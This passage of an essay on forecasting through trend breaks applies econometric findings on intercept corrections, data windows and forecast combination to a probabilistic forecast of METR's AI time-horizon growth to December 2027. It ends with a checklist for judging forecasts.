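AI's own record is short but more relevant. METR's time-horizon series covers about seven years and contains one clear change of slope. Laplace's rule gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance of another in the next year. The age-based formula gives 29% for a slope that is two and a half years old. Both estimates rest on a single break, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. They are still better starting points than 0.1%, because they are based on slope changes in AI's own record.

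### What economists have learned about breaks

Economists have long had to forecast through recessions, wars and changes of policy. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that sudden shifts in the average level of a quantity cause most of the serious failures in forecasting. A model that leaves out an important variable can forecast about as well as it fitted the past, provided nothing shifts. After a shift, the model keeps predicting a return to the old average, so it misses in the same direction every time. The paper compares protection against such shifts to insurance, because the protection makes forecasts less accurate in years when no break occurs.

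One way to protect a forecast against a break is to correct its starting point by adding the latest forecast error. If a model was two points too low this quarter, the forecaster raises its next forecast by two points. Castle and colleagues tested this on British economic growth from 2008 to 2011, and it cut one model's typical error from 1.65 percentage points to 0.98. The same adjustment made forecasts of unemployment from 2009 to 2014 less accurate. Unemployment rose much less than the fall in output would normally imply, and the models had no shift to correct. The typical error rose from 0.90 points to 1.10 in one model and from 1.08 to 1.37 in another.

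*Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) shows why starting from the latest value helps less with AI. Its algebra shows that this correction removes the whole bias after a one-off shift in level, but not after a change in the trend itself. Suppose an index has been rising by 8 points a year and starts rising by 16. The old trend line will be 8 points too low after one year and 16 points too low after two. Restarting the forecast from the actual value at the end of the first year halves the second-year error to 8 points, but only a new slope would remove the rest.

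Forecasters can also protect against a break by giving recent data more weight. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared several ways of doing this on simulated series, with 500 runs for each case. The break was a shift in level soon after forecasting began, and the largest shift was seven times the smallest. The table shows the change in typical error compared with weighting all the data equally.

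| Method | No break | Smallest break | Largest break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the last 20 observations | +9% | +2% | −42% |
| Use only the last 60 observations | +2% | −1% | −21% |
| Discount old data quickly | +25% | +17% | −42% |
| Discount old data slowly | +4% | −2% | −37% |
| Average the forecasts from every possible starting date | +1% | −2% | −27% |
| Test for a break, then gradually switch to new data | 0% | 0% | −18% |

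Using only the last 20 observations helps on average if the chance of the largest break is above roughly 18%, since 0.18 × 42 is about the same as 0.82 × 9. Averaging over starting dates helps if that chance is above about 4%. Averaging is the better choice for a forecaster who doesn't know whether a break has happened, and it doesn't require them to decide when one happened.

Discarding the old data can be a mistake even when a break is certain. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that data from before a break can still improve a forecast, because an estimate from a few new observations is very noisy. Old data help most when the break is small, when few observations have followed it and when the series has become noisier. For a change of slope, a rough rule follows from the same trade-off:

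weight on the new slope = change² / (change² + error²)

Here the change is the difference between the slopes, and the error is the typical error in estimating that difference. In the earlier example of an index whose slope doubled from 8 points a year, the error was 7.6 points after one year, 4.1 after 18 months and 2.6 after two years. The weight on the new slope should therefore be about 53%, then 79%, then 90%. Settling halfway between two trends, as Todd did, is reasonable a year after a break but too cautious after two. (In practice the forecaster has to use an estimate of the change, so the weights are approximate.)

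The third protection is to average several methods. The M competitions test forecasting methods on large collections of business, economic and other data. Simple methods did well in the first three, according to INSEAD's *decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models*, while more sophisticated ones gained an advantage in the fourth, which used 100,000 time series. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in that contest were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The winner was almost 10% more accurate than the benchmark, a standard combination of methods. None of the six pure machine-learning methods beat the benchmark.

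Averaging also dilutes the best method's forecasts with less accurate ones. In Castle and colleagues' tests, the average of all the methods had a typical error of 1.16 points for growth, compared with 0.98 for the best method and 2.62 for the worst. For unemployment, its typical error was 1.00, compared with 0.79 for the best and 1.37 for the worst. The average was never among the top two, but it was never close to the worst either, and nobody could have known beforehand which method would be most accurate.

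### A forecast of the time horizon for December 2027

Suppose we want to forecast the factor by which METR's longest 50% time horizon for a public model will grow between December 2026 and December 2027, on a fixed set of tasks. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human task times hardly affect the doubling time, so forecasting a factor rather than a number of hours avoids part of the measurement problem.

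The no-change forecast for the next 12 months is a factor of 1. Kinniment and colleagues give a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, so the trend forecast is a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10.

The current slope began around the middle of 2024, so it is two and a half years old and has an age-based chance of 2.5/3.5, or 71%, of lasting another year. The remaining 29% covers both a slowdown and a speed-up. For the slowdown, the forecaster can use the old seven-month doubling time, which gives growth by a factor of 3.3 over the year. For the speed-up, a two-month doubling time gives a factor of 64. This pace is 1.8 times the current rate, close to the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic.

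Dividing the 29% between faster and slower progress is a judgement. AI's help with research is a reason to expect faster progress, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Part of the growth since 2024 may have been a one-time gain from expanding reinforcement learning, which would be a reason to expect slower progress. An even split of 14.5% each is a reasonable start.

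The range comes from listing the outcomes from lowest to highest and adding up their weights. The first 14.5% of the probability is at 3.3, the next 71% at 10 and the last 14.5% at 64. The median is therefore 10, and the 80% range, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, is 3.3 to 64.

In this version, a small change in the weights can move the ends of the range too much. If the weight on the faster slope fell from 11% to 9%, the top of the range would drop from 64 to 10. This version also ignores how real results scatter around any trend. The forecaster can fix both problems in a spreadsheet by picking a slope at random according to the weights, multiplying its factor by a random error, and repeating this several thousand times. With a typical error of a factor of 1.65 in either direction, the median is still 10 and the 80% range is 3.7 to 50. The size of that error is an assumption, because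 the record is too short to measure it well.

| View of the coming year | Weights: slower / current / faster | Median factor | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of a break | 0 / 100 / 0 | 10 | 5.3 to 19 |
| Even split of the break | 14.5 / 71 / 14.5 | 10 | 3.7 to 50 |
| A break would probably be a slowdown | 24 / 71 / 5 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 21 |
| A break would probably be a speed-up | 5 / 71 / 24 | 12 | 5.1 to 71 |
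| Data confirm the slope only up to mid-2026 | 21.5 / 57 / 21.5 | 10 | 3.1 to 67 |
| Halfway between the old slope and the current one | 50 / 50 / 0 | 5.8 | 2.1 to 15 |

As long as the current slope has most of the weight, the median stays between about 9 and 12. The top of the range moves much more, from 19 to 71. Allowing for a break therefore matters most for questions about extreme outcomes. The chance of at least 20-fold growth is 9% in the first row and 20% in the second.

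The average is less useful than the median here. With an even split and no random error, the average factor is 17, and more than half of it comes from a slope that has a 14.5% chance of occurring.

These calculations apply the slower or faster slope to the whole year, but a break could come partway through. If it came after six months, the factors would be 5.8 and 25 instead of 3.3 and 64, and the 80% range would narrow to 4.8–25. The wider range is safer, because a break could already have happened without anyone being able to confirm it.

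Someone who needs an answer in hours has to multiply by a starting value. If the starting value were 40 hours, the median forecast would be about 400 hours, with an 80% range of about 150 to 2,000. Uncertainty in the starting value would widen that range.

#### Checking the limits

Chips and money don't rule out any of the three slopes within a year, since most of the data centres that will open in 2027 are already under construction. Measurement is the tighter limit. Starting from 40 hours, 64-fold growth would give 2,560 hours, more than a person works in a year. METR couldn't time someone on a new task of that length before the forecast was due, and at $100 an hour each attempt would cost $256,000. METR's measurements are already unreliable above 16 hours. The question should therefore state in advance how it will be resolved if METR can't measure the best model, for example by using an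 estimate from a named index.

Over five years, the same 3.6-month doubling would multiply the horizon by about 100,000, turning 40 hours into roughly 2,000 years of one person's work. That result is absurd, so forecasts that far ahead need a different measure.

#### Revising the forecast

The slower slope predicts a 1.8-fold increase by June 2027, the current slope a 3.2-fold increase and the faster slope an 8-fold increase. If METR then measures a sixfold increase, and the typical error is the same as before, the weight on the faster slope should rise from 14.5% to about 28%, while the weight on the slower slope falls to about 2%. The current slope would still have about 71%, so one surprising model should change the forecast but leave the current trend as the most likely one.

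The forecaster should also revise the forecast after any change to METR's tasks or scoring, even between the planned dates. Writing down the expected values in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

### How much weight to give to causes

The weights in the example come mostly from the trend's age. Some forecasters would consider nothing else and keep extrapolating until the data show that the trend has ended. They can point to many predicted slowdowns that didn't happen. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from an American policy institute, describes a paper arguing that time horizons were following an S-curve and were about to level off. On the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend.

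Others think a trend means little unless the forecaster knows what drives it. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that time alone doesn't produce progress. The seven-month doubling, the reader argued, had depended on a series of separate advances, including reasoning and reinforcement learning, and most of these seemed to have limits. The argument is reasonable, but the reader also expected a plateau by the end of 2025, and the longest horizon more than doubled between November 2025 and February 2026.

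Extrapolation can still miss a break in a trend, even though past predictions of a slowdown were wrong. Someone who extended the time-horizon trend in early 2024 missed the speed-up, and someone who extended processor speeds in 2004 missed the end of their growth. An S-curve and an exponential look nearly the same until the S-curve bends, so a new model that falls on the trend line can rule out a plateau this month but not one two years away.

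Knowing the cause can sometimes reveal a break in advance. Until 1957 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane. Grace notes that a ballistic missile can travel that far only if it flies at thousands of miles an hour, and that rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds. Plane speeds alone gave no sign of a break, but someone who also followed rocket speeds could have predicted that the record would jump as soon as a rocket had enough range.

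Such cases are uncommon because many conditions have to be met. According to Castle and colleagues, the break has to be predictable, and relevant information has to exist and be available in time. The forecaster also needs a model that uses this information and a way to choose that model, and the resulting forecast has to be accurate enough to be useful. Few people outside the companies could have met all these conditions for reasoning models in early 2024.

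The growth forecasts suggest how to combine the two approaches. A model that related growth to inflation and interest rates had a typical error of 2.04 points, compared with 1.61 from assuming that growth would stay the same. When Castle and colleagues used the same estimated relationships to predict changes from the latest value, the error fell to 1.14. Knowledge of causes helped only after they stopped the model from pulling its forecasts back to an outdated average.

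This is a reason to start a one-year AI forecast from the latest results and the current slope, then use causes to adjust the weights. A large adjustment is justified only if the cause comes with a size and a date. For example, "At this rate, training will need more chips than the company can buy by 2028" includes both and can be checked, unlike "Reinforcement learning must run out eventually."

Longer forecasts should give more weight to the causes of progress. The age-based chance that the current slope lasts ten more years is only 20%, so a forecast for 2036 depends mainly on what replaces it. The forecaster therefore has to explain what would make progress faster or slower. Such explanations have a poor record, so the forecast's range should be wide.

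### A checklist for someone else's forecast

- Could a stranger tell whether the forecast came true, including which test, version and setup count?
- What would the no-change rule and the plain trend have predicted, and what justifies any difference?
- When do the data begin, and how much does the answer change with another starting date?
- Is there a range as well as a central estimate, and does it widen with time?
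- How likely does the forecaster think a break is in each direction, and which past cases support that?
- If the forecast relies on a cause, how large is the effect and when should it appear?
- How much money, computing power and human work would the predicted growth require?
- What result would change the forecaster's mind, and by what date?
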